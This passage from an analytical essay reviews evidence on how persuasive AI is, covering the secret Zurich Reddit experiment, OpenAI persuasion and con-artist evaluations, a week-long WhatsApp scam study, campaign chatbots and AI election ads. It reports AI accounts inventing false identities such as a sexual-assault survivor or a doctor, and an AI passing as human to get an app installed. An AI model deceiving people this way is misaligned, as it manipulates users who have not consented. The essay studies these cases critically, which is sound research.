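"Regular users" had written at least 30 comments on the forum in the year before the experiment, and "experts" had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year. Personal information barely helped, as in most other research. Training a model to imitate successful human comments roughly halved its success rate.

Random assignment makes the three AI conditions comparable with one another, but the researchers did not randomly assign posts to AI or human commenters. People choose which posts to answer, and many of their comments are probably quick remarks, whereas the AI made a full attempt every time. The researchers also did not have the AI answer posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. They report that the AI's lead remained after they adjusted for how soon each comment appeared, so replying early does not seem to explain it.

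The results cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts because the researchers discarded any that were later deleted. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* criticises the study for not controlling for deleted posts, bots, trolls or how the reward system works, and suggests that some posters may have been AI.

Deleted posts probably can't explain all of the AI accounts' lead. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the accounts wrote 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas. That rate of 7.7% is still more than twice the human rate, even though the human rate uses an easier standard. It counts a person's opening comment as a success if a delta came anywhere in the discussion below it, while the 7.7% counts every follow-up reply as a separate attempt.

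The comparison with experts is the most impressive result, because these users had shown they could change minds on this forum. But they were hobbyists, and their averages include comments they gave little thought to.

### False identities and the decision not to publish

The AI accounts often invented a personal history to support an argument. The Decoder describes one that claimed to be a male survivor of sexual assault and another that claimed to have been a surrogate mother. Others posed as doctors, lawyers and veterans. The researchers falsely told the models that the users had given informed consent, and instructed the models not to worry about ethics or privacy.

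The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after data collection had ended. They called it psychological manipulation of people who had not agreed to take part, and filed a complaint with the university. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, calls it one of the worst violations of research ethics she has seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worries about harm to the forum, whose members may no longer trust that they are arguing with people.

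The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but said the subject was important enough to justify it and that telling people would have made the study impossible. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but judged the risks minimal and did not try to stop publication. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university's ethics committee had warned beforehand that the project would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its decisions are not legally binding. After the public criticism and Reddit's legal demands, the researchers decided not to publish.

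### Why the two percentiles are not comparable

In the September 2024 version of its *o1 system card*, a report on a model's abilities and risks, OpenAI describes collecting old Reddit posts and having models write replies, none of which it posted on the forum. Human raters read a post with either a human or an AI reply and scored the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. OpenAI collected 3,000 such ratings. Its "percentile" is the chance that a randomly chosen AI reply scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. For GPT-4o, that chance was 78.1%.

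The Zurich researchers calculated the share of the AI's comments that won a delta, then ranked it among the shares for individual users. Comparing shares can give a very different number from comparing single replies, even with the same data.

Suppose we apply OpenAI's method to the Zurich results, picking one generic AI comment and one human comment at random. Only the AI's comment wins a delta in about 16% of pairs, and only the human's does in about 2%. The remaining 81% or so are ties, nearly always because neither comment wins a delta. If we split the ties evenly, the AI comes out ahead 57% of the time. The same result therefore places AI at the 98th percentile by the Zurich method and at the 57th by a version of OpenAI's. The lower figure is not a better estimate of AI's ability, because deltas are a cruder measure than a five-point rating.

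If ratings of human and AI replies follow bell curves with the same spread, a 78% chance of winning means that GPT-4o's average reply is about 1.1 standard deviations better than the average human reply. Writers' averages vary less than single replies because each writer's good and bad replies partly cancel out. If the averages vary half as much, GPT-4o's average is 2.2 of these smaller standard deviations above the typical writer's, which is roughly the 99th percentile of writers. So the difference in method could account for the entire gap between 78 and 98, without any hidden ability.

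Other differences also make the gap hard to interpret:

- **The human replies.** OpenAI says it collected "existing persuasive human responses", which should be harder to beat than ordinary comments, of which only about 3% win a delta.
- **The judges.** OpenAI's raters were scoring arguments about somebody else's opinion. The Reddit posters had to decide whether their own view had changed, and they had asked people to challenge it.
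- **The models.** Linch attributes the Zurich result to GPT-4o, but the generic and personalised comments came from a combination of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Only the community-aligned condition used GPT-4o alone, with extra training, and it reached the 88th percentile among regular users and the 75th among experts.
- **The date.** In the December version of OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), which tested a newer GPT-4o, the models scored about 80 to 90%.

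The Zurich percentile is also less precise than it looks. The generic AI's true success rate could be as low as 12%, which would place it between the 88th percentile (a 9% rate) and the 98th (17%).

One difference does support Linch. Choosing the best of 16 drafts probably made the AI more persuasive, and a test that uses a model's first draft would miss that gain. But neither study measured how large the gain was. Measuring it would require comparing first drafts with selected ones on the same posts, using the same measure of success.

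The Zurich study also fits poorly with the "(probably) not in the world" of Linch's title. It took place in a real-world setting, and AI did far better than most of the people it competed with, although they were not professionals.

### Better evidence that tests understate ability

OpenAI's report has stronger evidence for Linch's general point, from a simulated game in which one model plays a con artist trying to get money from another. o1-preview received a payment in 25.8% of 1,000 conversations without its safety measures and in 11.6% with them. For the smaller o1-mini, the rate fell from 14.8% to 0.7%. OpenAI says the rates fell mainly because the models refused to play the con artist. Testing only the protected versions would therefore have underestimated what the models could do.

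The victim in this game was GPT-4o, and what works on a chatbot may not work on a person. Refusals seem to matter less for ordinary argument. On the r/ChangeMyView test, o1-preview scored 75.7% without its safety measures and 81.8% with them. Under-elicitation is therefore probably a bigger problem in tests of fraud and manipulation than in debates about pensions, where models usually comply fully.

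Even a model that is willing to persuade may be less persuasive than it could be in a test without further training or persuasive prompting, the methods that AISI found increased persuasiveness most. But the contest with debaters and canvassers used instructions chosen for their persuasiveness, so it should underestimate the model's ability less than a simple test would.

### Did secrecy or lying help?

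Secrecy alone is unlikely to explain the Zurich result. In the 2025 debates between people and GPT-4, participants facing the AI recognised it about three-quarters of the time, according to Reason's *AI Chatbots Might Already Be Better Than Humans at Debating* (2025). Participants who thought they were debating an AI moved further towards their opponent's position than those who thought they were debating a person. The researchers suggest that losing to a machine may hurt people's pride less. But they did not randomly assign whether participants believed their opponent was an AI, and an opponent who knew a lot of facts could both change someone's mind and make them suspect an AI.

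Secrecy did make the false biographies on Reddit possible, since an account that admits to being an AI can't claim to have worked as a doctor. No condition required the AI to be honest, so the experiment can't support Munger's reading, in *do not worry about ethical implications*, that invented stories changed more minds than the truth. The Decoder says the false identities were apparently part of the personalised condition. If they appeared only there, lying and personal information together added about one percentage point over the generic AI. If the generic AI also invented identities, the study doesn't show how much they helped.

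Linch values the study partly because it was unfair. Harmful persuasion in the real world "will almost certainly also be unethical and unfair", Linch argues, so an experiment in which the AI deceives people may be a better guide to it than a carefully supervised one. This is a good reason not to treat results from honest AI as an upper limit, since someone running a romance scam or a network of covert political accounts will not tell the model to stick to the truth. But it follows only that the honest experiments leave something out. The amount deception adds could differ greatly between a political argument and a request for money.

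The models lied easily, but the researchers had given them an excuse by telling them that the users had consented. The lies are therefore weaker evidence of what models would do without such an excuse.

### A week of texting with a stranger

A short political chat can't test the long relationships that Linch counts as persuasion. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, which examined whether AI could replace the workers who build trust with victims in long-running investment scams.

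The researchers recruited volunteers from a university community and its networks for what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. Each participant exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days, and agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a person, and the other was an AI system, based mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that posed as a person. The conversations were platonic. On the last day, both partners asked the participant to install a harmless app. The researchers told everyone the truth afterwards.

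Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished. About ten of them (46%) did what the AI asked, and four (18%) did what the human asked. Participants also reported more trust in the AI overall (p = 0.007). A difference at least this large would occur in fewer than one in a hundred such studies if participants really trusted both partners equally.

Gressel and colleagues call the difference in compliance significant, but it is a difference of only six people, with ten complying with the AI and four with the human. The confidence intervals for the compliance rates are wide, at about 27 to 65% for the AI and 7 to 39% for the human partners. Because every participant had both partners, the right significance test depends on how many people complied with only one of them. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, six people complied only with the AI and none only with the human,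 which gives a p-value of about 0.03. If nobody installed both, ten complied only with the AI and four only with the human, and the p-value is about 0.18. The true difference could therefore be very large or close to zero.

The study had weaknesses besides its small sample. The human partners recommended a puzzle game and the AI recommended a productivity app, so some participants may simply have preferred one app to the other. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training who did this as part of their normal work, although VICE describes them as scammers. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of experience and much stronger motivation. The ten people who withdrew, mostly for lack of time or interest, may also have been harder to win over than those who stayed.

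The trust result is more secure because each participant rated both partners, which removes the effect of some people being more trusting than others. The study also shows that an AI could pass as human for a week. Some participants had doubts, but nearly all of them decided that their partner was a person. After learning that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one.

Long replies can't explain this success, because the researchers told the AI to keep its messages to between 10 and 30 words. It also waited before answering. Participants still sent it 70 to 80% of their messages, and some described it as attentive and a good listener. AI may therefore have an advantage in long relationships that depends little on how many facts it can supply, but the evidence for this is one small study in which the AI competed with briefly trained university staff.

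Gressel and colleagues also interviewed people who had worked inside scam organisations. From late 2024 onwards they asked 34 of them about AI, and all 34 said they had used ChatGPT in their daily work, for tasks such as translating and drafting replies. None described an operation that AI ran from start to finish, partly because forced labour was still cheaper. The organisations left the final stage, where victims hand over large sums, to their most skilled people, and insiders considered it too important to automate. These organisations had no ethical objection to using AI and had a lot of money at stake, so their use of people for this stage is some evidence that the models of 2024 and 2025 were not yet as good as an experienced professional at the hardest part of the job.

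## What happened when campaigns and propagandists used AI?

Political campaigns have as much reason as scammers to use whatever works. In the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026, some campaigns had chatbots hold text-message conversations with voters, and others ran video advertisements containing AI-made images. Republicans paid for most of the AI advertising and then lost badly. Two weeks after the vote, Tadepalli cited this result and the failures of foreign propagandists to argue that AI's persuasive power in studies does not carry over to the real world.

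### Chatbots that text voters

To set up a texting agent, a campaign first gives a vendor its website, speeches, press releases and anything else it wants the agent to know, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Tom Carroll, founder of the vendor Convos.ai, says his company's agent will discuss only that material, which lowers the risk of a conversation going wrong.

The vendor then decides how the agent should behave. Carroll says in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) that Convos has its bots introduce themselves in a sentence and ask a question. Vector Political, a Democratic firm, trains its agents in deep canvassing and has them connect a voter's experiences to the candidate or cause. A second bot checks each answer for mistakes.

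Convos also scores every voter from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (ready to work for the campaign), and campaigns use the scores to decide whom to contact again. For some campaigns, learning where voters stand matters as much as persuading them. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in a strongly Republican part of West Virginia, told CBS News that he wanted voters to feel listened to. He planned to have human phone bankers follow up on the chats, and he himself called many of the people the agent had rated as disagreeing with him.

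Unlike the AI that beat the debaters with long replies full of facts, these campaign agents write briefly, keep to the candidate's own material and, in Vector's case, rely on a technique that did poorly in the Levers study. Campaigns had sensible reasons for these choices, since a false claim in a candidate's name could do real damage. But even a clear failure by such an agent would be weak evidence about the kind of AI that won in the experiments.

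Vector partner Marty Santalucia told CBS News that the firm had sent over 3 million texts during the campaign, leading to over 35,000 conversations, or roughly one for every 85 texts. Parsi's campaign sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 recipients (1.7%) exchanged messages with the agent. Santalucia said that 10 to 20% of people who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour.

Tadepalli combines these figures as if they described one campaign, writing that it got a response from only 1.7% of voters and that 10 to 20% of those stayed for an hour or more. The 1.7% comes from Parsi's campaign, but the 10 to 20% comes from Vector's experience with its own agents. The 1.7% also counts only people who had a back-and-forth, so it may leave out some who replied once and stopped.

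That distinction could matter a lot. In July, Santalucia told NPR that 5 to 10% of people respond to Vector's texts, and that 10 to 20% of those exchange ten or more messages. By then the firm had sent 2.5 million texts and counted 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one conversation for every 100 texts. That figure and the response rate could both be right if most replies are too short to count as conversations, or if many people receive several texts before they answer one. An hour-long conversation may involve much less than an hour of attention, because people often leave a text unanswered for a while.

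Low response rates limit how many people a chatbot can persuade, but they don't measure how well it persuades those who answer. According to Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist quoted by NPR, a human writes and sends the first text in almost all cases, and the AI takes over only when someone replies. CBS News describes the agent as making the first contact, so practice may vary. Where Wilson is right, people who ignored the first text never heard from the AI. The 1.7% is also hard to interpret because Tadepalli doesn't compare it with the rate for ordinary campaign texts.

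These conversations could have changed few votes even if they worked as well as the ones in experiments. The *Nature* study found gains in intended votes from 1.4 percentage points in the US to 7.2 in Canada. At those rates, Vector's 35,000 conversations would have won roughly 500 to 2,500 votes, spread over all of its clients, and Parsi's 400 would have won roughly 6 to 29. No poll could detect changes that small, so we should expect to see no effect from text canvassing whether or not the chatbots were persuasive.

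The firms' own figures cover texts, replies and minutes of conversation, which also don't show whether voters were persuaded. A voter who chats for an hour may have supported the candidate all along. To measure persuasion, a campaign would have to assign voters to the agent at random.

The vendors do offer anecdotes. Santalucia told CBS News about a woman who, after 30 to 45 minutes with an agent that had introduced itself as a "digital assistant", described coming to terms with her parents' racism and said she had never told anyone before. Some participants in the week-long WhatsApp experiment similarly found the AI attentive and a good listener. But Santalucia sells the product, and people can confide in a chatbot without changing their vote.

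These agents were still used fairly little. Convos worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and aimed for more than 100 in 2026. By July it had reached about half that number. Vendors told NPR that their clients don't like to discuss the technology in public, partly to protect their methods and partly because they don't know how voters will react. Some people in the texting industry object to the technology altogether. Josh Justice, who runs the texting platform Peerly, considers it unethical to use generative AI to communicate with voters. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which works for progressives, thinks the danger of false or offensive messages outweighs the benefits.

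### AI-generated advertisements

Far more money went into video. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, kept a running count of ads that campaigns and outside groups made or enhanced with AI.

| Date of count | AI ads found | Spending on them | Republican share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | about $20 million | – |
| Early September | 164 | just under $80 million | 83% |
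| 11 October | 220 | $137 million | 88% |
| Latest estimate | – | at least $187 million | over 90% |

The first two rows come from Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), and the third from IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026). The last comes from KMUW's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), an NPR story. The Wesleyan project had found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the whole 2024 cycle. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), which summarises a report by the fact-checking organisation Poynter, puts the increase at more than 3,000-fold. Deck also writes that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads. The 90% is more likely a share of spending, because in October Republicans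 accounted for 88% of the money but only 81% of the ads.

The $187 million is an estimate of what sponsors paid to show the ads, not what they paid for AI. It is probably too low, since the researchers had to rely on news reports, disclaimers and student coders who looked for signs of AI. As of September, 69% of the ads they had found carried no disclaimer.

The total also covers very different uses of AI. *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads* (Salon, 2026) describes uses ranging from realistic deepfakes of politicians to small visual touch-ups that a viewer might never notice. One deepfake showed a Louisiana Senate candidate driving a school bus full of undocumented immigrants. Another showed Anthony Fauci running around a state fair with a huge syringe.

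AI seems to have attracted campaigns mainly because it was cheap and fast. The ad maker Fred Davis estimates that a scene that once cost $2 million to film now costs about $200,000 to generate, IBTimes UK reports. Campaigns also need a constant supply of material for social media. The Democratic strategist Basil Smikle told KMUW that a candidate who posts nothing there looks inactive. Campaigns could therefore have good reason to switch to AI even if the resulting ad persuaded slightly fewer people than a filmed one.

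Strategists from both parties were unimpressed. Smikle thinks the ads were often too absurd to sway people and mattered less than traditional ones, which work best when real people tell true stories. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist in Texas, couldn't remember a single AI ad from the campaign, though he considers them useful for reinforcing a message with a picture, such as an opponent dancing with someone unpopular. Tadepalli cites Poynter's reporting as evidence that the campaigns acknowledged the ads weren't very effective. Strategists see private polling and have long experience, so their opinions deserve some weight. But Smikle and Steinhauser gave KMUW only general impressions, and many of the advertisers had just lost, which would make almost any advertising look bad.

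The ads may even have hurt the candidates they were meant to help. Democrats mostly avoided AI ads and used their opponents' ads as evidence that Republicans couldn't be trusted (Shuham, 2026, *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*). In one ad, James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, walked past televisions showing AI-made attacks on him and said he didn't need AI because the truth about his opponent was bad enough. Another of his ads was labeled "Made by humans, not AI."

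FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) reports that in a Marist survey in March, 85% of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms. A Texan programmer told KMUW that an AI ad makes him think the campaign doesn't care about what it is doing. An attitude survey and a single interview can't establish that the ads lost anyone votes, but they give a plausible reason why a recognisably artificial video might persuade less well than an ordinary one.

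### Tadepalli's argument from the polls

Tadepalli finds the overall results more compelling than the strategists' opinions. If AI messages changed minds, Tadepalli argues, voters should have swung late in the campaign towards whichever side sent the most, and the polls would have missed part of that swing. Republicans did most of the AI advertising, so they should have beaten their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli concludes that whatever moved voters doesn't look like AI persuasion.

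The polling figures are sound. Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026) examined 27 races for governor and the Senate and found that polls had understated the Democratic margin by about 4 points on average, and by at least 2 points in 23 of those races. Morris's *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (2026) puts the average at 3.5 points across House, Senate and governors' races, compared with a typical miss of 2.8 points since 1998.

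It is much less clear that these errors measure persuasion. Polls go wrong either because voters change their minds after the last interviews or because pollsters misjudge who will vote, and Morris attributes most of the 2026 error to the second cause.

Morris calculates how much turnout alone changed the electorate. Trump beat Harris by 1.5 points in 2024. If both candidates' voters had turned out at the same rate in 2026, the people who voted in the midterms would have favoured Trump by the same margin in 2024. According to The Voter Poll, a survey of people who voted, they had favoured Harris by about 5 points. The difference in turnout therefore moved the electorate by about 6.5 points. Morris's model had allowed for only 3, so it missed about 3.5 points of the Democratic margin.

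Other pollsters made similar mistakes. Many published one result for registered voters and another for the people they considered likely to vote. Morris found 32 such cases from the last three weeks, and in 25 of them the likely-voter result was more Republican. Those 25 likely-voter results missed by 4.4 points on average, while the registered-voter results missed by 2.6, slightly less than a typical polling error. In KJZZ's *How well did polls predict the blue wave?* (2026), the Democratic pollster Anna Greenberg says that pollsters adjust their results towards Republicans because they know Democrats are more willing to answer surveys, and that they also failed to foresee how many new people would vote.

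The little data on people changing sides shows no late swing towards Democrats and, if anything, a small one towards Republicans. In the final poll by Morris, from mid-October, 9% of Trump's 2024 voters who said they would definitely vote planned to back a Democrat for the House, and 89% planned to back a Republican. In The Voter Poll, the figures were 7% and 91%. Trump voters made up a little under half of the electorate, so this change would have been worth about 2 points of margin to Republicans. It is within the margin of error and may well be noise, but this is the part of the data closest to what Tadepalli wants to measure.

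The turnout explanation is not yet certain. Morris relies heavily on one set of polls and acknowledges that they would undercount Trump voters who had switched to the Democrats if those voters were less willing to answer. Pew Research Center wrote three days after the election that it was far too early to identify the causes. The petition experiments also suggest that persuasion can affect turnout, since AI got signatures mainly from people who already agreed with the cause. If the Republican ads were meant to bring out Republican voters, the turnout figures do not suggest that they succeeded, though turnout might have been even lower without them.

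Another problem is that a poll taken in mid-October already includes any change of mind that an ad caused in September. Wesleyan had counted $137 million of AI advertising by 11 October, so nearly three quarters of the $187 million came before the final three weeks of polling. If those earlier ads won votes, the effect would already be in the polls and would not show up as a gap between poll and result.

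Republicans did not choose at random which races would get AI ads, and the parties differed in more than their use of AI. Republicans also outspent Democrats on Senate advertising overall, by $267 million to $196 million between 28 September and 11 October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026). If doing worse than the polls predicted proves that AI ads failed, it proves the same about the conventional ads that Republicans bought with the rest of that money. Meanwhile, voters were deeply dissatisfied with Trump, and Democrats were more eager to vote. A national swing of this size would have hidden the effect of an ad campaign that won back a point for Republicans.

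Judging AI ads by election results would make them look effective in the Texas Senate primary and ineffective in November. During the Republican primary, an AI-made ad supporting Ken Paxton showed Senator John Cornyn dancing with a Democratic congresswoman, and Paxton won. Paxton's side also ran AI ads against Talarico, who beat him in the general election.

Comparisons between a few hand-picked states don't help much either, because they can't separate the effect of AI from everything else that happened there. Polls underestimated Talarico by about 9 points and Jon Ossoff, the Democratic senator in Georgia, by almost 10. Prominent AI ads had targeted both men, so these errors are what one would expect if the ads backfired. But the polls also missed by about 9 points in North Carolina, and these races were among the most closely watched in the country, with a great deal of advertising of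 all kinds.

Even without these problems, the ads would be a poor test of the ability that the experiments measured. The experiments found that AI was good at conversation, whereas an AI-made video is a short, fixed message whose content the campaign chooses. There is also no reason to expect a video to be more convincing just because software made the pictures.

Conventional video ads have small effects. In earlier experiments they moved Americans about 1 point on a 100-point scale, only about a quarter as far as the AI conversations in the *Nature* study did, and that was before the effect faded or the other side replied. The $187 million was also a modest sum. It covers every kind of race, while advertisers spent nearly $500 million on Senate races alone between 8 and 27 September, according to the Wesleyan Media Project. If a minority of the ads had an effect of ordinary size, it would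 be too small to distinguish from normal polling error.

The election does make a very large effect unlikely. If late AI advertising had moved voters by ten points, as conversations did in Canada and Poland, it is hard to see how Republicans could have fallen short of their polls almost everywhere. Tadepalli therefore has good grounds to say that AI-generated ads did not transform the midterms. The election is much weaker evidence about how persuasive chatbots are, because very few voters talked to a chatbot working for a campaign.

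### Covert influence operations

Governments that run secret propaganda campaigns care less than American candidates do about being caught lying. Tadepalli treats these governments as the most motivated and unscrupulous users of AI persuasion, and finds their record even less impressive than that of American campaigns.

The evidence comes from OpenAI, which has published reports since 2024 on people who use ChatGPT for influence operations, meaning covert efforts to shape opinion. The first report covered five operations and rated each on the Breakout Scale, which the researcher Ben Nimmo devised in 2020. The scale has six categories, based on how far an operation's material travels:

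1. It stays within one community on one platform.
2. It either appears on several platforms or spreads to new communities on one platform, but not both.
3. It spreads to new communities on several platforms.
4. It reaches audiences outside social media, for example when mainstream news outlets repeat it.
5. Celebrities or other prominent people pass it on.
6. It leads to a change of policy or some other concrete action, or includes a call to violence.

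None of the five operations scored above 2. Tadepalli adds that many of them had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because they describe what propagandists managed with the models available by early 2024, before any of the models that beat the debaters and canvassers existed. They don't show how far similar operations reach in 2026.

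The scale also measures distribution, which is only loosely related to persuasion. A brilliant argument posted by an account with no followers would score 1, while a crude fake that a newspaper repeats would score 4 even if no reader believed it. Low scores for AI-assisted propaganda could mean that the AI wrote badly, or that new accounts rarely find an audience, whoever writes their posts. Finding out whether AI helped would require comparing these operations with similar ones that didn't use it.

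OpenAI can report only the operations it catches using its own services. It can't detect a propagandist who runs an openly available model on private computers. The operations it catches may also be the clumsier ones, so their average reach could understate what more careful operators achieve. An operation that reached category 5 or 6 would be conspicuous even if OpenAI missed it, although people might not discover who was behind it or that AI had written the material.

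The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, found hundreds of sockpuppets (fake accounts posing as independent people) arguing that Nvidia should be allowed to sell its chips to China. Tadepalli also appeals to everyday experience, doubting that a one-line post from an unknown account has ever changed anyone's mind about this.

That is probably true of any single post. But hundreds of accounts together can make an opinion look more common than it is, and Linch's definition of persuasion explicitly includes changing what people think others believe. Someone influenced this way might not remember any particular post or notice that their view of public opinion had shifted, so readers' impressions are a weak test of whether such a campaign worked.

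The secret experiment on Reddit is some evidence against the claim that AI persuasion is absent from the real world. The AI accounts there were also unknown and dishonest, yet posters awarded them 137 deltas. But those posters had asked for counterarguments, while the propagandists in OpenAI's first report had to find their own audience and mostly failed.

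## Why would an advantage in experiments shrink outside them?

The propagandists in OpenAI's report and the campaigns that sent texts mostly struggled to find an audience. Simon and Tadepalli both think such obstacles explain why AI can have an advantage in experiments and still change little outside them. Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part, and writes that getting someone's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Tadepalli argues that participants in experiments volunteer their attention, read long replies and trust the AI by default, all of which a persuader normally has to earn.

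### Getting attention and keeping it

The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps. People first have to receive a message, and then they accept or reject it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, point out that most experiments on AI measure only the second step. The effect on everyone a campaign approaches depends on both:

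average effect = share who receive the message × effect on those who receive it

If 1% of the people approached have a conversation and it moves them 13 points, the average person approached moves 0.13 points.

Chen and colleagues tried to find out how hard it is to get people to start talking to a chatbot. They spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to do so and got 55 conversations. A second advertisement offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 102 (about 1.2%) wrote at least one message. Of those, 73 wrote at least two, so more than a quarter stopped after one message.

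Early departures hurt AI because it beat the debaters mainly by writing more and making more claims. But someone who leaves early may still have changed their mind. Simon reports that conversations in the Levers study were 41% to 52% more persuasive than single, static messages, so a single message had about two thirds of a conversation's effect or slightly more. Getting people to start therefore looks like a bigger obstacle than keeping them in the conversation, since a person who reads one good message and leaves could still get most of the effect, while a person who ignores the first text gets none.

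### Being trusted

A persuader who relies on facts needs people to believe those facts, and many Americans say they don't trust AI. The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) found in June that 57% of voters had little or no trust in AI to give accurate and unbiased information. In April, 63% of adults in Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) were uncomfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate.

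But general distrust of AI may not protect people once they are in a conversation. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned people to a chatbot that identified itself as an AI or to one that claimed to be human, and the two were equally persuasive. People in the *Nature* study of elections also knew they would talk to an AI, according to The Straits Times' *AI chatbots can influence voters, studies show*, and the conversation still changed their preferences.

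Who runs the chatbot may matter more, because a voter who receives a text from a candidate's chatbot knows which candidate it promotes and may discount its messages. Tadepalli's point about trust is therefore more convincing for campaign chatbots than for AI in general.

### Rival messages and fading

In most experiments the persuader has no opponent, but in an election the other side replies. If two equally good chatbots each moved a voter four points in opposite directions, the voter would end up roughly where they began. AI can then visibly swing opinion only if one side uses it much more or much better than the other.

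Messages people have already seen also compete with new ones, which may be why AI moved Americans less than Canadians and Poles in the *Nature* study. This fits Simon's view that existing opinions are hard to shift. But David Rand, one of the study's senior researchers, told AFP (via The Straits Times) that the results contradict a common belief in political psychology that people ignore facts that conflict with their identity or party. Chen and colleagues also found similar effects among people who had opposed the policy beforehand.

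Tadepalli suspects that people who join experiments hold their views weakly. That could be true even if AI persuades opponents well, because someone can oppose a policy, such as a higher minimum wage, without caring much about it.

The effects of both human and AI messages also fade. Chen and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a three-minute video in which a teacher argued for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state tuition. They measured support for immigrants' access to benefits on a five-point scale, immediately afterwards and five weeks later.

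| | Effect immediately | Effect after five weeks | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chatbot | 0.363 | 0.206 | 57% |
| Teacher's video | 0.349 | 0.196 | 56% |

Fading reduced both effects by almost the same proportion, so it gives no reason to rank AI below the teacher.

### A worked example

Together, these obstacles can leave a persuasive chatbot with almost no visible effect. The illustrative calculation below uses the numbers of texts and conversations that the Democratic firm Vector gave CBS News, and the American figures for the *Nature* study that Rand gave AFP, as The Straits Times reports.

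| Step | Assumption | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | – | 3,000,000 |
| Conversations | About one for every 85 texts | 35,000 |
| Voters who change their intended vote | 1 in 25 | 1,400 |
| Voters whose change lasts a month | One third | about 470 |

That comes to one changed intention for roughly every 2,100 texts, or one for every 6,400 after a month.

Several of the assumptions are generous. The 1 in 25 comes from people whom researchers paid to talk for several minutes, while a text conversation may end after a couple of messages. It also combines two chatbots with different results. Wilkins, in *AI Is Incredibly Good at Changing Voters' Minds, New Research Finds*, reports that the pro-Harris chatbot changed the vote of one person in 21 and the pro-Trump chatbot one in 35, which would give about 1,700 or 1,000 voters here. The candidates' net gains were smaller still, and would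 give about 500 to 700. The calculation also assumes that everyone who changes their mind goes on to vote, and that no rival campaign wins them back. The one-third figure is also uncertain, because the randomly assigned groups no longer differed reliably after a month.

Other assumptions may be too pessimistic. A campaign that texts people in the final week loses much less of its effect to fading, so its result would be closer to 1,400 than to 470. Candidates for lower offices are also less familiar than Trump and Harris, so a chatbot has more to tell people about them. At the rate of one in ten that Rand gave for Canada and Poland, 35,000 conversations would change 3,500 intended votes.

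### What does it cost to persuade a voter?

A small effect can still be worth buying if it is cheap. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues, published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*, that AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The preprint gives $48 to $74, and shows how Chen and colleagues calculated it:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ lasting effect on that person

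For AI, reaching a person means getting them into a conversation. The researchers assumed that each conversation has a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, the effect remaining about a month after their first experiment. To represent traditional campaigning, they used unskippable YouTube ads at 5 cents a view.

| Method | Cost of reaching one person | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
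|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, people recruited on Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement without payment | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

The AI costs about 5 cents per conversation. Nearly all the rest of the cost is for getting someone to talk to it, so a cheaper model would hardly change the total.

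Reach also limits how many votes a campaign can win at these prices. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would win about 5,500 votes. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the paid Meta advertisement to 130 million adults would win about 57,000 votes, and that a month of YouTube advertisements reaching 42 million people would win 21,000. They conclude that traditional campaigning is much easier to scale up. On their figures, however, the Meta and YouTube advertisements win votes at nearly the same rate, about 440 and 500 per million people reached. The Meta figure may be too high, because a university ran the advertisement and people may respond more readily to a university than to a campaign.

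AI's lower price depends mostly on two assumptions about how much of an experimental effect carries over to the real world. The researchers assumed that chatbots keep 100% of their effect and that advertisements keep only 1%. The 1% was the lowest answer from 12 experts they surveyed, and the median was 14%. At the median, an advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. If instead the chatbot kept only half of its effect, its cost would double to between $96 and $148, and its advantage would largely disappear.

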